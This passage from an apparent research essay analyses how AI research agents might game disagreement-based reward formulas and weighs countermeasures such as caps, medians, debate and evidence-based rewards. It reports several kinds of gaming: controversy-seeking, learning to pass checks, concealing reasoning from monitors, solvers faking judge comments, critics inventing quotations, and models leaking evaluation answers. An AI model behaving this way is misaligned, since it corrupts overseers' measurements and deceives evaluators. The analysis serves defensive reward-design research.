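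Measuring the spread of one proposal's scores is also hard. If the scores follow a bell curve, an estimate of the standard deviation from five raters will typically be off by about a third, and one from twenty raters by about a sixth. Estimates of error variance are even less accurate. When five raters each score one proposal twice, the typical error is about 63%, so the figure of 2.7 in the example would be very rough.

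Averaging over many proposals helps much more. With five raters on each of 100 proposals, the average standard deviation at a checkpoint would be accurate to about 3%. Re-scoring 20 proposals would reduce the typical error in the estimated error variance to about 14%. A team can detect a pattern of controversy-seeking across many proposals with far fewer raters per proposal than it would need to judge a single one.

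This still takes many ratings. A team would need 500 scores for one checkpoint if it chose 20 proposals and had five raters score the original, a repeat, a clarified version and a neutral version of each, with five held-out raters also scoring the original. Using the same few raters throughout would be easier to organise, but Chew and colleagues warn that with few raters or repeats it can be impossible to separate one source of disagreement from another.

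### Could an agent learn to pass the checks?

The checks work best when they don't affect the agent's reward. If developers rewarded only disagreement that persisted when raters scored the work again, the agent would gain less from confusing raters at random. It would have more reason to exploit their tastes or return to old disputes, because those disagreements are the most stable. The agent could also get around a rule that rewarded only disagreement that remained after the text was reworded neutrally, by making the claim itself provocative instead of the wording.

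The restatement test is safer to reward because the simplest way to pass it is to write clearly. An agent could also pass by opening with a slogan that everyone can repeat, so the test would discourage ambiguity but not provocation. The requirement to describe a result that would count against the claim makes it harder to pass with a slogan, though an agent could learn to add a test of the claim that only looks decisive.

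A panel is no longer held out once its scores enter the reward. It can lose some of its value even before that if developers repeatedly choose the checkpoint or bonus size that the panel likes best, because they are then selecting for its approval. They would need to replace the panel from time to time.

Rewarding raters' disagreements when they give good reasons would encourage the agent to supply those reasons. A proposal could include a respectable objection for sceptics to repeat and an exciting implication for supporters, making a shallow disagreement look serious. Penalising the agent for mentioning raters in its reasoning could be worse, because it might learn to seek controversy without mentioning them. The team would then lose one of the few checks that can reveal side-taking before anyone runs the experiment.

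## Which changes to the scoring formula limit it, and what do they cost?

Checks can reveal controversy-seeking, but they leave it just as profitable. To make it less profitable, developers have to change the reward formula.

The table applies some of these changes to the three proposals from the earlier calculations. The last column gives the share of attempts at B that must succeed before trying for B scores higher on average than always writing A or always writing C. It keeps the earlier assumption that a failed attempt at an insight gets a 4 from all five raters.

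| Reward | A, solid | B, contested insight | C, provocation | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus one standard deviation (λ = 1) | 7.63 | 9.18 | 8.69 | 91% |
| The same, with the bonus capped at 2 | 7.63 | 8.60 | 7.00 | 79% |
| The same, with no bonus if any score is below 3 | 7.63 | 9.18 | 5.00 | 70% |
| Second-highest score | 7 | 9 | 9 | Never pays better |
| Third-highest score | 7 | 8 | 2 | 75% |
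| Mean minus one standard deviation | 6.37 | 4.02 | 1.31 | Never pays better |
| Lowest score | 6 | 3 | 2 | Never pays better |

### Capping the bonus

A cap limits how much disagreement can add to the mean. With λ = 1 and a cap of 2 points, C drops below A, while B stays in first place. Any cap between about 1.0 and 2.6 gives the same order.

The cap also restores some of the incentive to persuade people. Once a proposal has reached the cap, more disagreement adds nothing, so only the mean matters. B's reward now rises from 8.6 to 8.89 if its two sceptics are persuaded and give it 7s, and falls to 7.6 if they are annoyed and give it 1s. Without a cap, the reward would fall in the first case and rise in the second.

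Below the cap, an agent can still gain by losing one supporter. Scores of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 5 have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2, so they earn 11, while five tens earn 10. Milder imitations also score slightly higher than A. The proposal that took a side in an old dispute and the one that catered to a single rater both had a mean of 5.8, so each earns 7.8.

Lowering λ as well closes most of these gaps. With λ = 0.5 and a cap of 1 point, B earns 7.6 and A earns 7.32, while those two imitations earn 6.8 and C earns 6. Scores of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 5 now earn 10, the same as five tens. But B's lead over A shrinks to 0.28 points, and the agent would have to succeed in 92% of its attempts before trying for an insight raised its average score, so this formula would probably teach it to write solid proposals instead.

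Caps also don't help an insight that only a minority admires. With λ = 1 and a cap of 2, no proposal with a mean below 5.63 can beat A. The divided proposal from the opening example, with scores of 9, 9, 3, 2 and 2, would get 7 and lose to A.

### Setting a quality floor

A quality floor is a minimum standard that a proposal must meet to earn any bonus for disagreement. The simplest floor requires every score to be at least 3. B just passes, but C has three 2s, so it gets only its mean of 5.

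But this gives every rater a veto over the bonus. If the sceptic who gave B a 3 had given it a 2, B's reward would have fallen from 9.18 to 6.4, well below A's. Larger panels make this worse. If each rater has a 10% chance of scoring a proposal below 3, the proposal loses its bonus 41% of the time with five raters and 65% with ten. Contested insights would lose the bonus more often than solid work because they attract more low scores.

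An agent could also learn to stay just above the floor. If it toned C down enough for the three opponents to give 3s instead of 2s, C would score 8.8, more than it did without a floor.

A floor on the average score gives one person less power to block the bonus, because one rater in five can move the mean by at most 1.8 points. Requiring a mean of at least 6 would deny the bonus to C and to the two imitations with means of 5.8, but also to the opening proposal, whose mean was 5.

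A separate soundness check avoids the veto by having checkers judge whether a proposal's claim is clear, whether its method could test that claim, and what result would count against it, rather than how good the proposal is. Someone who thinks B's central assumption is false can still agree that the experiment would test it. The provocation about hidden goals should fail, because re-examining two famous examples can't show that a whole line of research should stop. If two of three checkers are enough to pass a proposal, no single person can block it, and neither can low scores from the main panel.

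Li and colleagues' validity check on mathematics questions worked on the same principle and kept over 90% of the questions valid. Research proposals are harder to check, because sceptics may call a method unsound when they only doubt the idea. A soundness check would also pass a clear, testable proposal that repeats one side of an old dispute. If the checkers' verdict affects the reward, the agent has a reason to learn what satisfies them.

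### Requiring several champions

If each of five raters has a 20% chance of loving a proposal, it succeeds 67% of the time under the champion rule. Requiring more enthusiasts makes proposals with such narrow appeal much less likely to succeed.

| Champions required | Each rater has a 20% chance | 40% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| At least two | 26% | 66% | 91% |
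| At least three | 6% | 32% | 68% |

Requiring more champions gives the agent more reason to win people over. With five raters, broadening a proposal's appeal from 20% to 60% of raters multiplies its chance of success by 1.5 if it needs one champion, by 3.5 if it needs two, and by almost 12 if it needs three. But requiring three champions would also reject, about two-thirds of the time, an insight that 40% of experts love, which is the kind of proposal the champion rule was meant to rescue.

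Developers also have to decide how high a score a rater must give to count as a proposal's champion. If the threshold is 9, B and C each have two champions, so the rule scores them equally. If it is 8, B has three and C has two. Using the second- or third-highest score as the reward avoids setting a threshold, but the choice between them matters just as much, because C ties with B on the second-highest score and gets only a 2 on the third-highest.

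The percentages assume that raters decide independently. If two raters belong to the same camp, an agent that wins one of them by taking their side will probably win the other, which gives it a second champion. The same applies to reward models that share a base model. If all five raters always react alike, requiring three champions is no stricter than requiring one. Adding raters also weakens the rule. With ten raters and a 20% chance of winning each, a proposal gets at least two champions 62% of the time.

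### Giving each rater one vote per round

Developers could make votes scarce, as golden tickets are. Suppose each of five raters has one vote per round of fifty proposals, and a proposal's reward is the number of votes it gets. A rater who would have given a dozen provocative proposals a 10 can now vote for only one of them, so the agent can't earn twelve rewards from that rater with the same trick.

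Scarce votes make raters compare proposals, but they don't change raters' tastes. If A, B and C were the only proposals in a round, and the same five raters gave them the scores listed earlier, the first rater would vote for C, the third for B, and the last two for A. The second rater, who gave both B and C a 9, could vote for either, so C would still get at least one vote.

Catering to one rater becomes more attractive, because the agent only has to write that rater's favourite proposal of the round. With a fixed panel of five, it could win every vote by tailoring one proposal to each rater.

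The rule also slows learning. At least 45 of the 50 proposals get no reward, however good they are, and a contested insight can be among them because the one rater who admired it slightly preferred another proposal. A training algorithm learns from the losing proposals too, unlike a funding agency, which needs only a few winners. Under this rule, a proposal that nearly won gets the same zero reward as one that was merely provocative.

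### Raters who know the rule

Human raters may have a stake in which ideas succeed, and once they know the formula they can score strategically. Under a champion rule, supporters can give a 10 to any proposal they want to win. With a floor of 3, an opponent who thinks a proposal deserves a 4 can give it a 2 to remove its bonus.

With a variance bonus, an opponent's lower score can raise the reward. Suppose the sceptic who gave B a 3 actually thinks it deserves a 1. At λ = 1, an honest 1 would raise B's reward from 9.18 to 9.39. A 5 would lower the reward the most, to 9.10. A sceptic who understood the formula would therefore understate their objection, while supporters would exaggerate their approval by turning 8s into 10s. The scores would no longer show what the experts think, and any reward model trained on them would learn the distortions.

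A median resists exaggerated scores better. With five raters, it is the third-highest score. A supporter who gave B a 9 can't raise its median by giving a 10, and a sceptic can't lower it by giving a 1. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses cautious estimates of a median to train models when raters may misreport their preferences. It also shows that discouraging misreporting can make the trained model serve the raters' real preferences less well.

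The median ranks B first, with 8 points to A's 7, without any bonus. It can give a high score to an insight that convinces most of a panel, even if the rest are badly offended. An insight that convinces only two raters out of five still scores low, as the opening proposal does with a median of 3.

Votes are harder to exaggerate than scores because every vote counts the same. Raters can still use them tactically, for example by not voting for their favourite when they expect a colleague to support it, or by trading votes.

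### Treating disagreement as a warning

Research on reward hacking has mostly done the opposite and lowered the reward when evaluators disagree. The idea is that if one of five reward models scores an answer much higher than the others do, the agent has probably found a flaw in that model.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two such rules. One used the lowest of five models' scores as the reward. The other used

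reward = mean − λ × variance,

which is a variance bonus with the sign reversed. A larger model stood in for the true judge and supplied the preference labels for training the five. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate the disagreement among human labellers.

The researchers then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each question. With the flipped labels, choosing by the plain mean eventually led to worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Neither cautious rule had this problem. In reinforcement learning, both rules reduced the problem but prevented it completely only when the researchers also added a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

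Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. They compared reward models that had scored about equally well on ordinary test data. As reinforcement learning changed the outputs, the models' rankings of them increasingly diverged. Growing disagreement was therefore a sign that the agent was producing outputs the reward models couldn't judge reliably.

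Some hacks produced no disagreement because all the reward models in the ensemble made the same mistake. In one task, about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the trained model's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. A penalty for disagreement can't prevent these changes, since all the reward models scored lists and longer summaries higher.

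Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this by splitting each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part that is the judge's own. If the parts are independent and there are J judges, then

variance of the mean's error = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. Suppose there are five judges and each one's own error has a variance of 1. The expected disagreement is 0.8, whatever the shared error. If the judges share no error, the mean's error has a variance of 0.2. If their shared error has a variance of 4, the figure is 4.2, and the disagreement is still 0.8.

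Detecting an error that all the judges share requires evidence of quality other than their scores. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better.

Penalties may add little to ordinary averaging. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions. Selecting by the lowest score gave 10.8%, as did penalizing disagreement, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. This was a weak test because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found small differences between ways of combining scores, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Penalties might matter more under the much heavier selection that Coste and colleagues used.

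### Dropping disputed samples

A gentler approach is to learn nothing from outputs on which judges disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, with two language models as judges. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more probable. If the judges disagreed too much about an answer, the researchers replaced its reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in the group, so that it had no direct effect on training.

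On the medical questions, dropping answers when the judges' ratings were more than 1.2 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5 (30% of the scale) raised the model's final score from 0.307 to 0.347. This removed about 5% of answers. The best model trained with a single judge scored 0.339.

The threshold mattered a lot. On a smaller set of the medical questions, dropping 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 14% lowered it to 0.251. Dropping only 2% also lowered it, to 0.273, which is hard to explain and suggests that some of these differences come from chance variation between training runs. On the science questions, the best setting dropped about 24% of answers and scored 0.412, but its advantage over the best single judge, which scored 0.406, was not statistically significant.

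Applied to research proposals, the same threshold would drop B and C, whose highest and lowest scores are 67% and 89% of the scale apart, so only A would influence training. It would probably drop more than half of all proposals, given how often ICLR reviewers' scores for one paper differ by 4 points or more. Dropping B is milder than penalising it, because the agent doesn't directly learn to avoid contested ideas. But the agent gets no training in writing them either, and they become rarer as solid proposals become more probable.

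Liu and colleagues warn that their rule could discard a case in which one judge spots a safety problem that the other misses. The rule could also discard a proposal whose value only one judge can see.

### Paying for the warning signal

A variance bonus rewards an agent for the same disagreement that these methods use to detect reward hacking. If reward models supply the scores, the agent can earn the bonus by writing proposals so unusual that the models score them almost at random. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, training already tends to push outputs in that direction, and the bonus would speed this up.

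Penalizing disagreement would create the opposite problem by giving an agent an even stronger reason to avoid contested ideas than training on the average would. Under the mean rule, B trails A by 0.4 points. Subtracting one standard deviation widens the gap to 2.35 points, and using the lowest score widens it to 3.

The conflict is partly over how to interpret disagreement between models. Coste and colleagues' five models were all meant to predict the same judge, so any disagreement between them had to be error. But models of different raters may disagree because the raters themselves disagree.

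Developers could separate a reward model's uncertainty from real disagreement between raters by training several copies of the model for each rater. Suppose they train three copies for each of five raters. If the copies for one rater predict scores of 2, 5 and 9, their predictions for that rater are unreliable, and a penalty makes sense. If all the copies for one rater predict a 9 and all the copies for another predict a 3, the predicted disagreement is more likely to be real. A formula could subtract the spread within each rater's copies and add a bonus for the spread between raters.

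This would need fifteen models instead of five, and it would still reward real disagreement caused by taste or provocation. The copies might also be too alike for comparisons between them to reveal their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to overrate the same outputs, and that ensembles worked better when each member was pretrained separately, which is expensive.

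### Rewarding agreement across camps

Another approach is *bridging-based ranking*, which favours content that appeals to people who usually disagree with each other. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) presents it as an alternative to engagement-based ranking, meant to make conflict more constructive rather than to make everyone think alike.

Its best-known use is Community Notes, the system on X that attaches users' explanatory notes to misleading posts. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method under the system's original name. Users rate notes as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and a model predicts each rating as

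predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position).

The model estimates the positions based on which raters tend to like the same notes, a technique called *matrix factorization*. Their meaning isn't set in advance, but in practice they often reflect political views. The product of a rater's position and a note's position raises the predicted rating when the two are on the same side, and so have the same sign, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

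Fitting the model sets all these numbers to minimise the squared errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness, leniency and the overall average is five times as heavy as the penalty on positions (0.15 against 0.03), so the fit attributes as much of the ratings as possible to positions. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, positions account for the whole pattern and the note's helpfulness stays near zero. Positions can't account for both sides rating it 1, so in that case its helpfulness has to rise.

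A note counts as helpful if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if the score is −0.08 or lower. The system then removes raters whose early ratings matched these provisional labels less than 66% of the time or whose own notes did badly, and refits the model. This step removed about half of the raters in the original data. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same penalties and thresholds for the current algorithm's core model. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still uses a single dimension for positions.

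The method seems to select better notes than a simple vote. In one survey, people who saw a note it had chosen were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by a simple vote, which required at least 84% of raters to call a note helpful. The 41% may be inflated, because Wojcik and colleagues had used that survey to choose their algorithm. In a later survey, the reduction for the algorithm's notes was 26%.

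For research proposals, a simplified version of agreement across camps would average the scores within each camp and then average the two results. Suppose the first three raters in each list belong to one camp and the last two to the other. The proposal that took a side, with scores of 8, 8, 7, 3 and 3, gets 5.3, down from an ordinary mean of 5.8. B gets 6.1 if its supporters all come from one camp and 6.6 if they come from both. A gets 7 and wins in either case. This rule is therefore fairer than the ordinary mean because it removes the benefit of joining a faction, but it still doesn't reward a contested insight.

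*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) suggests training language models to write notes, using a note's predicted helpfulness as the reward. It warns of a related danger, that a model trained on that reward alone would find "a safe, bland optimum". The model might also learn to write inaccurate notes that persuade everyone. To counter blandness, the paper suggests also rewarding novelty, which would bring back the problem of rewarding a sign of originality instead of originality itself.

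Models can already do well by this standard. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters on the left, on the right and in between all rated AI-written notes higher than human-written ones. The AI seemed most effective on topics with established authoritative sources, which new research ideas usually lack.

Evidence on ranking by predicted agreement is weaker. One of the five ranking methods in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. Together, the five methods reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations over the study. This method's own effect was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant, and the method reduced the time people spent on X. Because the experiment changed only what participants saw, it couldn't show how people would change what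 they post if a whole platform ranked posts this way.

Developers could also use the position model to make the bonus more selective. They would estimate each rater's position from earlier proposals, subtract the disagreement that positions explain, and reward only the rest. At λ = 1, the proposal that took a side would then earn about 6.2 instead of 8.1, while B would keep its 9.18 if its supporters came from both camps. If they all came from one camp, B would earn only 7.1, less than A. New ideas often split a field into its existing camps, so this bonus could undervalue many of them. C would still earn 7.8 because its admirers' own camp is divided about it, so this bonus would also need a cap.

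A research field may also have several disputes at once, and a single dimension would capture only the largest. Copying the filter on raters would be a mistake, because a rater who often disagrees with the final verdict may be the only one able to recognise an unusual idea.

### Debate between models

Unlike the previous rules, which combine scores in different ways, debate is meant to improve the scores themselves by giving the judge an argument against each proposal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.

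One model acted as both a solver, which answered a problem, and a critic, which wrote a short case against the answer. A weaker model then read both and judged eight times whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was r, the share of judgments in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by writing fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every answer, and its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stable accuracy is probably more useful than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key wouldn't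 know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early experiments, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply in an added round made up for much of the judge's weakness.

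In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. They mostly don't mind if the critic misleads, provided the solver learns to give correct answers, because developers discard the critic after training. They acknowledge that a word limit might stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

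Debate could make a variance bonus safer by removing enthusiasm that doesn't survive an objection. A critic could point out that C's method can't deliver the promised results, or that an ambiguous proposal leaves out what the researchers would measure. Suppose C's two enthusiasts lowered their scores to 5 after reading the critique. At λ = 1, C's reward would fall from 8.69 to 4.67. B's reward would still be 8.10 if its three supporters each took off one point.

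But a mathematics problem has a right answer, so a good critic can often show that a wrong one is wrong. When an insight is contested, the critic always has something reasonable to say, because competent experts already doubt it. If the judge has to decide whether the idea is correct, the critic may win most of the time, and debate would then work like a penalty for disagreement. It might be fairer to have the models debate whether the proposed experiment would test the idea. Kenton and colleagues haven't tested debate on questions like these, and they expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect when there is no objective answer.

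### Comparing the rules

None of these rules stops every kind of gaming, and those that preserve the largest rewards for contested insights generally also leave agents the most ways to imitate such insights. Several work better together, such as a soundness check and a modest cap.

| Rule | Gaming it limits | Gaming it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the bonus | Extreme division and provoking opponents beyond the cap | Mild provocation, taking a side, one rater's taste | Insights with a low average still lose |
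| Minimum for every score | Proposals that some raters consider worthless | Provocation just above the minimum | One rater can veto an insight |
| Separate soundness check | Ambiguity and claims the method can't test | Taking a side, one rater's taste | More reviewing, and checkers may confuse doubtful with unsound |
| Several champions | One rater's taste | Taking a side when a camp has several raters | Insights with few admirers fail |
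| One vote per rater per round | Repeating the same trick on one rater | Writing each rater's favourite | Most proposals earn nothing, so learning is slow |
| Median score | Exaggerated scores and narrow appeal | Taking the majority's side | Insights that convince only a minority fail |
| Penalty for disagreement | Exploiting one reward model's errors | Errors that all the models share | A stronger bias against contested work than under the mean rule |
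| Dropping disputed samples | The same errors, when judges are far apart | Errors that all the judges share | The agent never learns from contested insights |
| Agreement across camps | Taking a side | Bland or misleading proposals that please everyone | Solid work still beats contested insights |
| Bonus only for disagreement that camps don't explain | Taking a side | Provocation, ambiguity, one rater's taste | Insights that divide a field along old lines lose most of the bonus |
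| Debate | Overclaiming and vagueness that a critic can expose | Manipulation of the judge by the critic | Slower training, and critics may defeat sound but unproven ideas |

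## Should disagreement be rewarded only after evidence arrives, or not at all?

Every formula so far sets the reward when raters read a proposal, before anyone knows whether the idea works. Developers could instead wait until someone has tested the idea and base the reward on the result. Or they could leave disagreement out of the reward and use it only to choose which proposals get more review, discussion or experiments.

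### Rewarding progress instead of uncertainty

A *learning-progress reward* depends on how much a game-playing agent's prediction error falls, rather than on how large the error is. Errors on the noisy TV never shrink, so the agent gets no reward for watching it.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, gave an agent two models. One predicts what the agent will see next. The other estimates how wrong the first model would have been before its latest update. The agent's bonus is

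bonus = estimated error before the update − actual error after it,

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. They tried this in Mountain Car, a simple driving task, and counted how many of 100 regions the agent visited. In one version, the agent could take an extra action that replaced its view with random numbers. The agent visited 76.5% of the regions in the ordinary version and 67.0% in the noisy one. An agent using Pathak and colleagues' bonus for disagreement between predictors fell further, from 91.2% to 61.0%. With only five runs of each, the gap of 6 points in the noisy version could be chance, but the disagreement agent does seem to have lost more to the distraction.

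Bhaskara and Wang (2026) found in *Curiosity-Critic* that the simplest version of the idea can fail. Their agent moved around a grid of 900 squares. Half of the squares always showed the same pattern, and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the agent's model predicted the learnable half.

| What the agent earned a bonus for | Final error on learnable squares |
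|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Current error minus an estimate of the error that will always remain | 1.86 |
| The same, using the true remaining error | 1.74 |

Rewarding the fall in error after one update did worse than moving at random, because a single observation gives a very noisy measure of progress. Bhaskara and Wang did better by training a second model, the critic, to estimate how much error would remain no matter how long training lasted. The critic only has to learn how hard a square is to predict, which is easier than learning the pattern. Its estimate for the random squares was within 5% of the true value after 400 steps. The grid is tiny, though, and they haven't tested the method in anything more complex.

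### From games to research proposals

A research agent would include a test in each proposal. Raters would score the proposal before anyone ran the test, and again once they knew the result. The contested insight about hidden goals already includes such a test, on another team's models.

The closest equivalent of a learning-progress reward would be based on how much disagreement falls. Suppose the contested insight B passes its test and its scores change from 9, 9, 8, 3 and 4 to 9, 9, 9, 8 and 8. Their standard deviation falls by about 2.1. The provocation C fails its test, and all five raters now give it a 2, so its standard deviation falls by 3.7. C therefore earns a larger reward than B, even though C was wrong and B was right. A vague proposal could also earn a large reward, because running an experiment forces someone to choose one interpretation, and that alone can end the disagreement.

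Rewarding a rise in the average score would stop C from benefiting, but it would also reward a deliberately weak first draft. A draft that goes from 4 to 8 gets 4 points, while an honest one that goes from 7 to 8.5 gets only 1.5. Rewarding the final score removes this incentive, because the honest proposal then gets 8.5 points and the other gets 8. If developers still want to measure progress, they can subtract a baseline the agent can't affect, such as the average final score of other agents' proposals on the same question.

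If the reward depends on the scores raters give after seeing the result, it doesn't need a term for disagreement. Sceptics who were wrong can raise their scores at that point.

But the final score can still discourage risky ideas. Suppose an insight ends with an average score of 8.6 if it works and 3 if it fails, while a solid proposal always ends with 7. Trying for an insight has the higher expected score only if it works more than 71% of the time, because a scale ending at 10 can't score a successful insight much above competent work. If a successful insight could score 20, a success rate of 24% would be enough. That would encourage risky ideas, which is what advocates of rewarding disagreement want, without rewarding anyone for dividing raters.

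A larger reward also makes a false success more valuable. Suppose a worthless idea has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, and passing earns 20. If the agent can run the test six times and report the best result, the idea passes 26% of the time and earns 7.5 on average, more than the solid proposal. So someone other than the agent has to run the test, or at least count the attempts.

### What happened when researchers tested the ideas

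Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, measured how much experts' opinions of research ideas change after the ideas are tested. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea about prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers from 1 to 10, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those other experts had given the original proposals.

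| Average score | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the tests and lower afterwards, although the final differences were too small to be statistically significant with 43 ideas. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Reviewers had often assumed that a method would work, but after the tests they noticed weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

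Excitement is the score closest to a champion's enthusiasm, and excitement before the test was a poor guide to excitement after it. The correlation was −0.32 among the AI ideas, which isn't clearly different from zero with 24 ideas, and 0.21 among the human ideas. A champion rule applied to the first scores would have rewarded enthusiasm that mostly didn't last.

Testing also exposed problems that raters can miss when they only read a proposal. One idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another was so vague that the researcher testing it would have had to invent the method, so Si and colleagues dropped it from the study. The researchers changed some experiments. In six AI ideas, they replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those six out didn't alter the main result. All the ideas were about prompting, so the fall in scores might be larger or smaller for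 other kinds of research.

This kind of evidence is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each completed project, and $50 for each review, or about $2,900 per idea before computing costs. Testing 10,000 proposals the same way would cost about $29 million and take roughly a million hours of skilled work.

### Letting AI run the tests

AI systems can test an idea with much less effort when the idea is a change to a program. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a benchmark result. They used it on two problems: training a small language model faster and improving how another model learns mathematics. On the first problem, two Claude models could run more than 90% of their own ideas.

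The researchers then used the test results as the reward for training Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose ideas. This improved the average result but not the best one. The model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out, and it spent less time reasoning. The best result matters more for discovery, so basing the reward on evidence didn't solve the problem that led people to reward disagreement. Averaging test results can favour safe ideas, just as averaging raters' scores can.

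Evidence doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Several times during early development, models changed the program in a way that leaked the text they were supposed to predict. The researchers had to freeze the evaluation settings and write a prediction function that made such leaks impossible.

### Paying for surprise

Another way to use evidence is to reward an agent when a result changes someone's mind. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that explores a dataset without a research question. It proposes a hypothesis and asks a language model many times whether the hypothesis is true. Then it runs an analysis, shows the model the result and asks again. If the model's estimated belief crosses 50%, the result counts as a surprise. The system uses surprises as a reward to decide which line of hypotheses to explore next, but doesn't train the language model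 on them.

The answers given before the analysis still count after it, so a surprise requires a large change in the answers. For example, if 24 of 30 answers are "true" before the analysis and 3 of 30 are "true" afterwards, the estimated belief falls from 25/32, or 78%, to 28/62, or 45%.

Across 21 datasets, this search found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. People with advanced degrees in science or technology found 67% of the discoveries they checked surprising. When the search instead used the model's direct judgments of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, 11–21% of the discoveries surprised people.

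But people rated the discoveries as about equally interesting and useful whichever reward the search had used. Surprise therefore seems easier to measure than value, and it isn't a good substitute for it. The model's belief also shifted from "true" to "false" more often than the other way, so much of the reward came from plausible hypotheses that turned out to be wrong. Such results can be useful, but an agent trained on this reward could learn to produce them deliberately. Testing a false claim might lower belief from 80% to 5%, a shift of 75 points, while answering an open question might raise it from 50% to 95%, a shift of only 45.

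A system can also reward the same surprise more than once. The original system compared every result with what the model had believed at the start, even when earlier discoveries already implied the answer. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) updated the model's beliefs with related discoveries, and 37.5% of its surprises were no longer surprising. Experts who checked a sample agreed that earlier discoveries were informative about 13 of 44 surprising results in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. A research agent could similarly collect repeated rewards by proposing new versions of a dispute that an experiment had already settled.

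### Making champions answer for their picks

Evidence could also determine how much each champion's opinion counts. Suppose developers test the proposals that raters champion and give each champion credit equal to

credit = final score − panel's original average.

A rater who champions a proposal with an average rating of 5 gains 3 points if it ends at 8 and loses 3 if it ends at 2. Championing a solid proposal that starts and ends at 7 earns no points, so raters can't build a good record by backing safe work. Developers could then give more weight to champions with more points.

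The records would take a long time to become reliable, because long shots usually fail. Suppose a champion with no special insight has a 10% chance of picking a success. The chance of at least three successes in ten picks is 7%. Among twenty such champions, there is a 77% chance that at least one will do that well by luck. A champion whose true success rate was 30% would reach three successes in ten picks only 62% of the time.

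An agent could also exploit the champions' track records. If one champion's vote counts three times as much as another's, the agent has three times as much reason to learn that champion's tastes. Once it has learned them, the champion's earlier record may no longer predict how good their new picks are. Developers would have to keep testing the champion's recent picks and lower the champion's weight if those picks started to fail.

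### Questions that no experiment will settle soon

If proposals earn nothing until they are tested, an agent that chooses its own topics will learn to choose questions that someone can test within the training run. Comparing each proposal only with others on the same question removes the advantage of switching topics, but proposals on questions that have no test still earn nothing.

This is a serious problem for conceptual alignment research. Suppose an agent argues in a proposal that a model's willingness to accept correction won't survive once the model is much more capable than its overseers. Experiments on current models would provide some evidence, but experts who disagree about whether current models are a good guide to future ones would probably keep disagreeing. If the agent needs a test to earn its reward, it might test a narrower question about current models and present the result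 as an answer to the original one.

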